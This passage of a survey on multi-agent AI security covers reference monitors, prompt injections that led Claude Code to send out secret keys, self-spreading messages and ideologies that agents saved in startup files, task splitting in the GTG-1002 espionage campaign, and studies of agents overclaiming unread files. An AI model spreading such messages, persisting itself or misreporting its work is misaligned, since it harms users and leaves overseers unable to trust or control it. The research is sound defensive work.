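| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hidden labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels proved genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before changes | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses, including how well the orchestrator noticed risks, but it reduced final harm only in OpenClaw. Proving that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three harnesses, though only slightly in OpenClaw. As with the signed token in the email experiment, proving a subagent's identity doesn't show that it is acting safely, and it may make the orchestrator trust a compromised subagent more. Requiring a check first had little effect on harm, and in OpenCode it raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

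### Treating the model as an untrusted component

An orchestrator that trusts the wrong subagent can do less damage if software outside the model limits what the subagent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Fernandes, Jha and other computer-security researchers, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. It also argues that software called a reference monitor should decide what the agent may do, by checking every action against a policy before the action takes effect. The policy check in the email experiment is a simple example of a reference monitor.

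The system's security then doesn't depend on why a model requests a forbidden action. An attacker may have fooled it, it may have made a mistake, or it may have goals of its own. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, so the monitor has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it.

A TrustFork run with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Pi harness shows the difference between an instruction and an enforced limit. The user asked for a list of saved contacts, and the orchestrator told a subagent only to read the contacts file. A poisoned memory contained an instruction to replace a phone number whenever the subagent read the file, and the subagent followed it. A second subagent noticed that the new number looked odd, but the orchestrator reported it anyway and nobody restored the original. If the harness had given the first subagent read-only access, that subagent could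 not have changed the file, even with the poisoned memory.

One argument for the rule is that attackers have repeatedly found ways around defences built into models, first in image recognition and later in language models. Using a second model as the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can look for inputs that fool both. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) consider strengthening a model useful but often insufficient.

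With a written policy, people can also read the rules to see why the monitor blocked an action, and they can analyse the policy before using it. They can remove permissions without accidentally allowing something the policy used to forbid, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its case with eleven attacks on real products. In one, hidden text in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them to an attacker with `ping`, a command for testing network connections. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly let `ping` run without it. A stricter rule would have stopped the attack whatever the hidden text said. But the paper explains these attacks after the fact, when the missing rule is easier to identify, and doesn't test a system that would have stopped them.

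In an internal Anthropic test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't help against this attack, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses Claude could reach would reliably prevent the theft.

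Attacks still succeed less often against better models. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection test, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, and that the success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

Limits outside the model can also fail if they are too broad. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran code in an isolated virtual machine that could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's key to the service and instructions to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The upload went through because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by making the virtual machine reject any key except the one issued for that session.

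The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a similar mistake, in which an agent's permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying every permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition.

### What strict limits cost

Phone apps usually have a fixed purpose, so a developer can list in advance the permissions they need. An agent, however, may start by reading a document, discover that it needs a new tool, and follow instructions on a website to install it. A policy that forbids such installations will stop some attacks, but it will also stop some of the work people want agents to do. The isolated agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed fewer industrial tasks for much the same reason.

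Translating what a user wants into exact rules is also difficult. "Don't share anything sensitive" is clear enough to a person, but a program needs a list of what counts as sensitive. A model could write the rules for each task, but it might misunderstand the user or follow instructions planted by an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliable translation as an open problem.

Tracking where information came from is similarly difficult. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and a public web page, then writes a summary. The monitor can't determine which parts of the summary came from which source, so it has to treat the whole text as both confidential and untrusted. After a few more steps, nearly everything the agent writes has both labels, and the agent can't publish or act on any of it. Developers can allow exceptions, but someone has to decide that each one is safe.

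But strict limits can sometimes make an agent more useful. Before Anthropic introduced a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) in Claude Code, users had to approve many actions one by one, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Inside the sandbox, Claude can work within a chosen folder but has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because actions that could do little damage no longer needed approval.

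### Harmful actions that the rules allow

A permission check can't catch a harmful action that the agent is permitted to take. In one TrustFork task, the user asked an orchestrator running on Kimi-K2.6 to add a line to the computer's hosts file, which controls where the computer looks for a given internet address. The line would redirect traffic for what appeared to be a company's login address to an unknown server. One subagent refused to add it and explained the risk. The orchestrator then gave the job to another subagent, which called the line safe and added it.

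A policy based on the user's request would have allowed this change, because the user had asked for it. A policy against any change to the hosts file would have stopped it, along with legitimate changes. The first subagent's judgement was the best protection available, and the orchestrator ignored it.

Many harms require no special permission. The agents in Shen and colleagues' consultancy needed only permission to write in order to produce an unethical business plan. An agent can also report a false number to its orchestrator through an approved channel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not try to solve deception or factual errors inside models, and it acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that it reflects what people wanted.

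Limits can still reduce the damage from mistakes that a permission check can't detect. If a finance agent can pay at most $500 without a second approval, a single payment on a false invoice costs the company no more than $500.

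## Messages that copy themselves from agent to agent

Most harnesses let agents send messages and save notes, and an agent needs no other permission to pass on an instruction. If a message leads each agent that reads it to send it to others, it can reach agents that the attacker has no way of contacting, even if the attacker does nothing further. Researchers call an agent "infected" if it has taken up such a message and is likely to pass it on.

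### Two experiments from 2024

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) added a copying instruction to a prompt injection, so that an agent that followed it also repeated it in its output, where the next agent read it. They tested this on pipelines of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and in a simulated town where 10 to 50 agents talked to one another. The systems were highly susceptible, even when the agents didn't share all their messages.

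The town's software scored the messages in memory to decide which to bring back into an agent's context, so an injection with a high score was more likely to come up in a later conversation and reach another agent. As a defence, Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling each message that comes from another agent. The labels reduced the spread considerably when combined with existing safeguards.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an altered image instead of text. The simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read pictures, and each had an album of up to ten images. In every round, the agents split into random pairs. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image in its own album. Gu and colleagues tuned one image so that agents would choose it in almost any conversation and then produce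 a particular harmful sentence.

The researchers put this image in one agent's album in a population of 256 agents. By the 24th round, nearly all the agents had produced the harmful sentence. Ordinary injections, whether written as text or printed in an image, infected no agents. The researchers also tuned the image against two models, and it spread through a population split evenly between them.

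The largest simulation had one million agents, and the image reached almost all of them before the 32nd round. To save computing time, the researchers put the image in 1,024 albums at the start, so this run doesn't directly test the paper's claim that one infected agent is enough. The attacker also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers tuned the image against the same models the agents used.

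### The condition for growth

Whether a message keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects:

new cases per infected agent = contacts × chance of transmission

If an infected agent contacts five others that don't yet have the message, and each contact has a 30% chance of passing it on, the agent infects 1.5 others on average. At that rate the number of new infections grows with each generation. Starting from one agent in a large population, the tenth generation would have about 58 newly infected agents. If a defence halves the chance to 15%, each infected agent infects an average of 0.75 others, and the spread dies out after reaching an average of four agents, including the first.

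These figures are averages, and chance matters a lot at the beginning. If the five contacts are independent, a message that starts with one agent and spreads from each agent to an average of 1.5 others still dies out about 32% of the time. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a population is safe.

Gu and colleagues derived the same condition for their simulation. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that an agent asking a question passes it to its partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The share then changes at this rate:

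dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is the rate of new infections, halved because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. The second is the rate of recovery. When c is close to zero, the first term is larger only if β > 2γ, so the image spreads only in that case. The share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

With γ = 0.1, a carrier keeps the image for ten rounds on average and asks questions in five of them. If β = 0.3, there are 1.5 new cases per carrier, as in the example above, and about a third of the population ends up carrying the image. If β = 0.15, the image disappears.

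Above the threshold, the number of infected agents grows exponentially at first, so a large population offers little protection. If every contact transmits the image and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. By the same formula, starting the million-agent simulation with one carrier instead of 1,024 would also have added about 14 rounds.

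A defence can stop a message from spreading without blocking every transmission, but it has to block a larger share when agents have more contacts. If each infected agent has five contacts, a 15% chance of transmission produces an average of 0.75 new cases per agent, which is low enough for the spread to die out. With 20 contacts, the same chance produces an average of three.

### Memory, repeated contact and the shape of the network

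A longer memory gives an infected agent more time to infect others. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, an agent added an image to its album only when it answered a question, which happened in about half of the rounds. A new image would stay in a full album of ten for about 20 rounds, during which the agent would ask about ten questions. In an album of two, the image would last about four rounds and have about two chances to spread. With albums of two instead of ten, the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in the 16th round fell from 78–90% to 44–56%, depending on how the researchers had altered the image. The image still spread, but more slowly, as the formula predicts if most contacts transmit it.

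The number of contacts also depends on who can talk to whom. In a one-way chain, each agent has only one onward contact, so an infected agent can infect at most one other. If a message has a 30% chance of being passed on at each step, it has a 0.24% chance of getting through five steps. At the same 30% chance, an infected orchestrator with 20 subagents would infect six of them on average. A few well-connected agents can therefore keep a message spreading even when most agents have few contacts, and they are the best place to put a defence.

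Repeated contact makes transmission to a particular agent more likely. If each exposure independently has a 30% chance of infecting an agent, three exposures give a 66% chance. Sending the same three messages to three different agents would infect 0.9 agents on average, so a message usually spreads poorly in a group whose members mostly talk to each other.

Dividing agents into close-knit groups might slow an injection that needs only one exposure, but help spread a false belief that agents accept only after hearing it from several peers. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents adopt beliefs along an S-shaped curve, in which the first few exposures have little effect and further ones have much more. Beliefs spread further in networks with tight clusters, where an agent is more likely to hear the same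 claim from several neighbours.

In the same paper, an established belief was also harder to remove than to prevent. But giving an agent a simple prior belief could make it anything from very receptive to completely resistant, so developers may be able to protect agents in advance.

### Ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt

Both attacks from 2024 used material that made a model repeat it, much as a computer virus makes a machine copy it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents would spread a goal or ideology by persuading each other in ordinary messages. The researchers still instructed the first agent to spread the idea, but they tested whether the others would adopt it and pass it on.

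The first experiment used a team of six coding agents with a shared workspace and a list of programming tasks. One agent had instructions to promote an ideology and could only send direct messages. Two of the ideologies were mostly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans). After 30 turns, the researchers warned the other agents that their context was about to disappear and let them save notes. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the ideology.

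To produce the persuasive instructions, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite a pool of candidates over several generations. They kept the ones that spread best, mostly in tests on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The benign ideas spread more easily. In one run on Haiku 4.5, the agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. The ideology of AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents often discussed how to convert or "purge" agents that hadn't adopted it. Some changed startup files so the message would reappear, but seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to write the ideology into the settings of the cloud machine it was running on.

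Most of this spread came directly from the first agent. When that agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea to the rest, the idea usually did not get past the second agent.

### Surviving from one session to the next

The second experiment tested longer chains. An infected agent met a new agent, they exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, and the harness then erased their contexts. The new agent could infect another only if it had saved the idea in its files. Each agent could edit its startup file, modelled on OpenClaw's, which the harness added to the agent's instructions at the start of every session.

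Some ideologies survived ten such steps, but others changed as they spread. One message about American dominance started as a claim that the agents depended on American technology. Several steps later, it had become a note about their dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. The share of agents infected at each step hadn't fallen, so a monitor that counted only copies of the original ideology would have missed most of this spread. Counting every copy, however, would have exaggerated the danger.

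The most stable messages told each agent to copy the text word for word. Some also led agents to advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, alter a programming tool, delete a user's files or run an installation script from an unknown source. Versions of all four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attempt to spread a message that would make agents steal secrets failed on Haiku and had some success on Gemini.

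The table shows how often an agent carrying one of these action messages infected the next agent, depending on where it had stored the message.

| Where the agent stored the message | Next agent infected | Sender didn't pass it on | Receiver didn't adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup file, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Startup file, after infection by another agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
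| Another file, after infection by another agent | 17% | 68% | 14% |

At 55%, an agent needs to meet only two others for the message to keep spreading, compared with six at 17%. The rates differ mainly because agents often overlooked or ignored the message if it wasn't in the startup file. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions might therefore stop many such messages, but it would also remove a way for agents to remember their users' preferences.

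### What stopped the spread

The simplest and most effective defence was a paragraph in the startup file warning agents about self-spreading ideas. After the researchers added it, the action messages stopped spreading. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new messages to get past it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its own startup file. The warning therefore lowered the chance of transmission and raised the chance of recovery, which are the two terms in Gu and colleagues' equation.

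Agents with a programming task spread the messages less, mostly because they focused on the task and failed to pass them on. Agents were more suspicious when the prompt described the conversation as part of a social network. Agents with an empty startup file were more susceptible, but giving an agent a defined personality, such as a pirate, did not reliably protect it.

Resistance also varied by model, but more capable models were not always more resistant. Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages even when the researchers put them in its startup file, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers had evolved the messages on Haiku, so the results may understate how vulnerable the other models would be to messages designed for them.

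Filtering by style would be less reliable than a warning. The evolved messages often contained mystical or science-fiction language about consciousness, resonance and networks of minds. To test whether this language helped them spread, the researchers generated new messages without selecting them for success. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new messages and 99% of the evolved ones, so the language came mostly from how the models tend to write. Removing it made the harmful messages less effective on average, but some messages without it still spread well.

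Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, because these messages take a lot of resources to produce, often fail on other models and are easy to defend against. Anderson accepts that the risk currently looks easy to mitigate, but suggests it may look that way partly because the ideas that would emerge and spread among real agents are hard to simulate.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

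A warning works only if agents can recognise that something is spreading. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a kind of influence that is much harder to recognise. Earlier research found that instructing a model to love a particular number can change its apparently unrelated preferences. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Researchers don't fully understand why.

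Weckbecker and colleagues tried every three-digit number and chose the ten that most increased a model's preference for each of ten animals. They then arranged six agents in a chain and told the first to favour one of these numbers and spread this preference. Each agent wrote a message to the next. Afterwards, the researchers gave each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked for its favourite animal 200 times. They ran 20 conversations per number and discarded those that mentioned the target animal (under 1%).

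Talking about any number could change the agents' answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random numbers. The table compares how often agents running on Qwen2.5-7B named the animal after conversations about the chosen numbers and after conversations about random ones. A value of 2 means they named it twice as often after talking about the chosen numbers.

| Animal | First agent | Second agent | Fourth agent | Sixth agent |
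| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The effect weakened along the chain but often didn't disappear. At the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for three of the ten animals. Letting the conversation travel back along the chain made little difference, and tests with Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

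The paper also gives much larger figures, including a 437-fold increase at the sixth agent. That figure compares the agent's answers with those of a model that hadn't had any conversation, and random numbers also had a large effect where the increase was that extreme. Another figure, a sevenfold increase over random numbers, compares the best of ten chosen numbers with the average of ten random ones. The best of any ten numbers will usually beat an average, so the averages in the table are a fairer comparison.

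The researchers also looked for numbers that made agents answer factual questions more or less accurately, which would be more serious than a preference for lions. They used 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and a chain of three agents. The third agent answered 73.8% correctly after conversations about the "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after conversations about the "truthful" ones. The gap is statistically significant but amounts to about three questions. The same model scored 78.7% with no conversation at all, so talking about numbers lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. The subtitle of *Thought Virus* in the listing for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes these results better than the "viral misalignment" in the preprint's title.

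### Why the conclusions differ

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a strong effect that was easy to stop, while Weckbecker and colleagues found a weak one that might be hard to detect. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the first study, an agent had to adopt an idea, save it and promote it, so the message was visible to other agents and to any monitor. A copied message was as strong after ten steps as after two. The second study measured a shift in how often an agent gave a certain answer, and the shift became smaller as the message moved along the chain. A larger population would make the first kind of spread more dangerous, but it would have little effect on the second unless something renewed the bias.

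Weckbecker and colleagues also used different models, two with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller and older than most of those in *Mind Viruses*. The association between a number and an animal is specific to a model, so a team that mixes models might pass on the number without the preference.

Weckbecker and colleagues argue that their attack would get past filters that look for harmful content and defences that reword messages, but their main experiments didn't include such defences. The claim about filters is plausible, since a filter would find nothing about lions in a message about the number 613. But the agents discussed the number openly, so a monitor might notice their strange interest in it without knowing what it meant. Anderson considers this kind of influence much harder to filter than openly stated ideas.

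### Simulated populations and deployed agents

The simulations made it easier for messages to spread. Gu and colleagues paired agents at random each round. In *Mind Viruses*, agents started in nearly empty workspaces, usually had no task and could talk at length to whichever agent the harness had connected them to. Deployed agents usually have work to do and may exchange only a few short messages. Most companies that Reid and colleagues consulted didn't deliberately connect agents, so many deployed agents may have too few contacts for messages to spread.

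The simulations could understate the risk in other ways. They were short, while real agents may accumulate memories and contacts over months. An attacker could use a more effective method than rewriting messages with a single model. Cleaning up a large population would also be difficult, because any infected agents that were missed could reinfect the others.

Researchers also designed the message that started each experiment, so the results don't show how often such a message would arise by accident. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates the first appearance of a harmful strategy from its spread and from recovery. It proposes that agents may rarely invent a harmful shortcut but readily follow one that another agent presents as an established plan. If so, tests of single agents would find few problems even in a population where one rare mistake could affect many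 agents.

Self-copying messages are most useful to an attacker who can reach only a few outward-facing agents and wants to influence another with more permissions deeper inside a company. Other attackers may not need them. If coding agents share a machine, compromising one agent may be enough to control the machine. On a social network where any agent can read any post, an attacker could publish thousands of posts instead.

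The most direct evidence about real agents comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that connected tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts there to start self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also built a local imitation of the site, where their evolution method failed to produce a message that kept spreading. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and infected agents reposted only weak versions of the original. The researchers had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only when they added an installation script that overwrote the agent's startup file. The script then did the copying, so the agent no longer had to be persuaded to.

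The attempts on Moltbook are therefore confirmed, but a large outbreak is not. Public posts are an imperfect record because they don't show what an agent has saved in its own files, and an agent may repeat a message because its owner told it to. Smaller cases of spread are easier to establish. The imaginary contact list in the AI Village misled four agents, although nobody had designed that error to spread. Agents also cited their peers' behaviour during the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but Anderson considers it unclear how strongly that behaviour spread between agents.

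## Subagents given harmless-looking parts of a harmful task: the GTG-1002 campaign

If a parent agent splits a harmful task into parts that each look ordinary, its subagents can do harm because their contexts don't include the reason for the work. Hackers reportedly used subagents this way in September 2025 to break into companies and government agencies.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work of the intrusions.

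The human operators chose the targets and set up a framework around Claude Code. Claude acted as the orchestrator, dividing each intrusion into technical tasks for Claude subagents, such as scanning a network or extracting data. The framework kept track of progress and combined the results, sometimes over several days. The operators approved the main escalations, including the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to take. According to Anthropic, they made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and the human review took 5 to 20 minutes.

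Each subagent's task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also lied to Claude about who they were and presented the operation as legitimate security work.

The attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and the affected organisations. It later expanded its automatic detection of this kind of activity.

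### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) notes that government agencies usually publish such traces. Others questioned how autonomous the attacks were, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report a "marketing stunt".

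In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded to some of these criticisms. He said the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. He also said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that Claude waited for a human to review its reconnaissance before continuing. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but he didn't call the operation fully automatic. The figure of 80% to 90% therefore describes the work done after the framework was built.

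Klein based the attribution to China on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and smaller clues, such as the operators keeping office hours and pausing during a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have built its own, and suggested that the group may have wanted people to notice.

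Klein's reply helps the organisations that received the indicators, but nobody else can use it to check the account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders still don't know how the chains of agents worked or how often humans had to step in. This gap matters more for inherited risk than the doubt about China does. The claim that subagents had no information about the purpose of their tasks is plausible, but the public evidence for it is Anthropic's description of its own records.

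### The operators inherited Claude's errors

The operators also depended on what Claude told them. Anthropic says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which slowed them down. Murray suggests these errors might explain why so few intrusions succeeded.

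Newer models still report work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the agents' reports against records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agents didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

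The test was lenient, since seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. Nobody had pressed the agents to lie. Agents required to use subagents covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

A true report can also mislead an orchestrator if it leaves out a warning sign. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that an orchestrator that opened a forged file itself noticed that the file gave no source, and almost never accepted its claim. When a weaker subagent reported on the file instead, it mentioned the missing source in only 96 of 180 cases, and the orchestrator accepted the forged claim 75 times. When the subagent ran on the same strong model as the orchestrator, the error rate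 was no higher than for that model working alone, so the weaker model was more of a problem than delegation itself.

In a more mundane case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent didn't report that the World Bank site was blocking automated visitors, so the orchestrator kept sending it back to a page it couldn't open. In another run, a subagent correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because its own date for the book was 2022.

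### Why a subagent can't see the purpose

A subagent can refuse a task only on the basis of what it knows, and its parent controls much of what it knows by writing the task description. Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A parent could follow this advice without saying what the work is for.

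Developers also train models to accept some instructions without an explanation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, treats an orchestrator as its subagents' operator or user. An operator is normally a business that builds a product on Claude. Claude should usually follow an operator's unexplained instruction if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for it, but should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. Splitting a harmful task makes each instruction look less harmful, so each gets more benefit of the doubt than the whole task would.

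For example, suppose an orchestrator asks one subagent where a woman works, another which gym she uses, and a third how long the journey between them takes. There are ordinary reasons to ask any one of these questions, but someone who asks all three may be planning to follow her.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose that one user in 1,000 has a harmful purpose, and that a harmful task has five parts, each of which harmful users request five times as often as other users. A subagent that sees one part should put the chance of a harmful purpose at about 0.5%, which is too low to justify refusing. If the requests are independent evidence, an agent that sees all five should multiply the initial odds by five for each one:

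(1/999) × 5^5 ≈ 3.1

Odds of 3.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 76%. Even if every subagent judged its own part correctly, the harmful task would still go ahead.

Seeing all the parts would have helped less against GTG-1002. Security companies take many of the same steps when a client pays them to test its network. Honest testers would therefore make all five requests too, so the requests would not be independent evidence of an attack. A test differs from a break-in because the network's owner has consented, and Claude could not confirm that consent from the operators' messages.

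Hiding the attack's purpose from subagents, the usual explanation, can't fully explain why Claude cooperated, because an orchestrator that divides an attack into parts has presumably seen most of the plan. The operators' lies must have mattered as well. Anthropic's full report describes Claude dividing up the attacks, but its shorter summary says the operators did.

### Measuring refusals under delegation

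*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, a study from ICML 2026, examined whether models still recognise a harmful request when it is split across several files that subagents read. It tested five models in 11 conditions that varied how the request was split and how the agents were organised.

The results depended heavily on the model, and delegation doesn't weaken every model's refusals. DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean score of 0.591 in one of the conditions with subagents, where a higher score apparently means more compliance with harmful requests. The score may include partial compliance, so 59% of the requests didn't necessarily succeed. Qwen3.6-Plus resisted in every condition. Splitting the request made Gemma 4 31B noticeably more compliant when it worked alone, but its scores were close to zero whenever it used subagents. Its subagents may have refused, or the team may have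 failed to combine the parts.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks. Each model worked first alone and then as an orchestrator with one subagent running on the same model. The subagent saw only the orchestrator's instruction. The table gives percentages of all 49 tasks.

| Model | Alone, did the task in full | Orchestrator passed on the harmful intent | Subagent did what it was asked in full |
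| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that delegation greatly increases harm for most of the models. However, the first and last columns don't measure exactly the same thing. GPT-5's orchestrator usually rewrote the task to remove the harmful part, so some of its subagents may have fully carried out a harmless instruction. The orchestrators also worked under pressure, such as a deadline, that the single agents didn't face. With only 49 tasks, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points.

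The results from subagents with simulated tools are more convincing, because the researchers could count malicious actions. DeepSeek's subagents attempted malicious actions in 65.3% of tasks, and GPT-5's and Gemini's did so in 34.7%. Claude's subagents attempted none, and they refused in 65.3% of tasks even though Claude's orchestrator had removed the harmful intent from everything it delegated. A cautious subagent can evidently refuse some tasks without seeing the original request, but it may also refuse harmless ones.

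DeepSeek's results suggest a separate problem, which is that models may defer too readily to an orchestrator even when they have enough information to refuse. Its orchestrator usually passed on the harmful intent, and the subagent complied anyway. GPT-5 also fully carried out 61.2% of tasks as the subagent of a more permissive orchestrator.

Other comparisons of single agents and teams show how easily the test can affect the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared four ways of running six models in 62,808 evaluations. Splitting the input among several model calls and combining their answers caused roughly one extra safety failure for every 14 test items, but the paper attributes most of the increase to how the tests measured safety. Its benchmarks covered problems such as social bias and flattery, so the finding doesn't rule out a real loss of safety when someone deliberately splits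 a harmful task.

### Passing the purpose down

Telling every subagent the purpose of the whole task should help when an honest parent has left it out. It helps much less when the parent is working for an attacker, because the parent can give a false purpose, which may be more dangerous than none. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude was given a false reason for the work.

The harness could instead attach the user's own request to each subagent's task, so that the orchestrator couldn't alter it. The user could still lie, but would have to tell one story that fitted every part of the task. This wouldn't have stopped GTG-1002, whose story did fit, unless someone had also asked the networks' owners for their consent.

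Context limits are a fairly small obstacle if the statement of purpose is short. A 100-token statement would add 2,000 tokens across 20 subagents, whereas copying a 100,000-token conversation to each would add two million. Full copies would also spread any injected instructions, as in the OpenClaw tests. But a 100-token statement may omit the detail that would have made a subagent refuse.

Telling subagents the purpose of their work can conflict with privacy. A manager might use an agent to plan redundancies and have a subagent calculate notice periods for 12 employees. The calculation doesn't require the reason, and passing it on would put confidential plans into another context and perhaps another company's model. Anthropic also wants businesses to be able to give Claude instructions without always justifying them. Builders could have agents state the purpose only for work that could do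 serious harm, such as testing a network's defences, but that depends on recognising such work from its parts.

### Judging the whole task

A monitor that sees the original request and every subagent's actions can combine evidence that no single subagent has. Anderson says that all the current monitoring methods he knows of check each agent separately, and he cites work by Makins and others showing that this fails when someone has split the task. A whole-task monitor could read short records of each subagent's instructions and actions instead of putting everything into one context, but those records might omit the same details that subagents' reports leave out.

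The model provider has access to more information than any one harness, because it can compare many sessions and accounts. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through its sustained activity, even though the individual requests had seemed acceptable. But by then, the group had already broken into several organisations' systems.

Monitoring on this scale requires storing and linking records of what users do, and most of the people it flags may be innocent. Suppose 100 of a provider's million users are attackers, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Investigators would then examine the work of about 1,000 innocent users to find 90 attackers. Requiring stronger evidence before a human reads anything would protect more of those users but give attackers more time.

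Making agents more accountable for what they delegate has had mixed results. With a defence that Ying and colleagues call accountability tracing, DeepSeek passed on harmful intent in 6.1% of tasks, down from 65.3%. But with the same defence, GPT-5's subagents fully carried out 53.1% of tasks, up from 36.7%.

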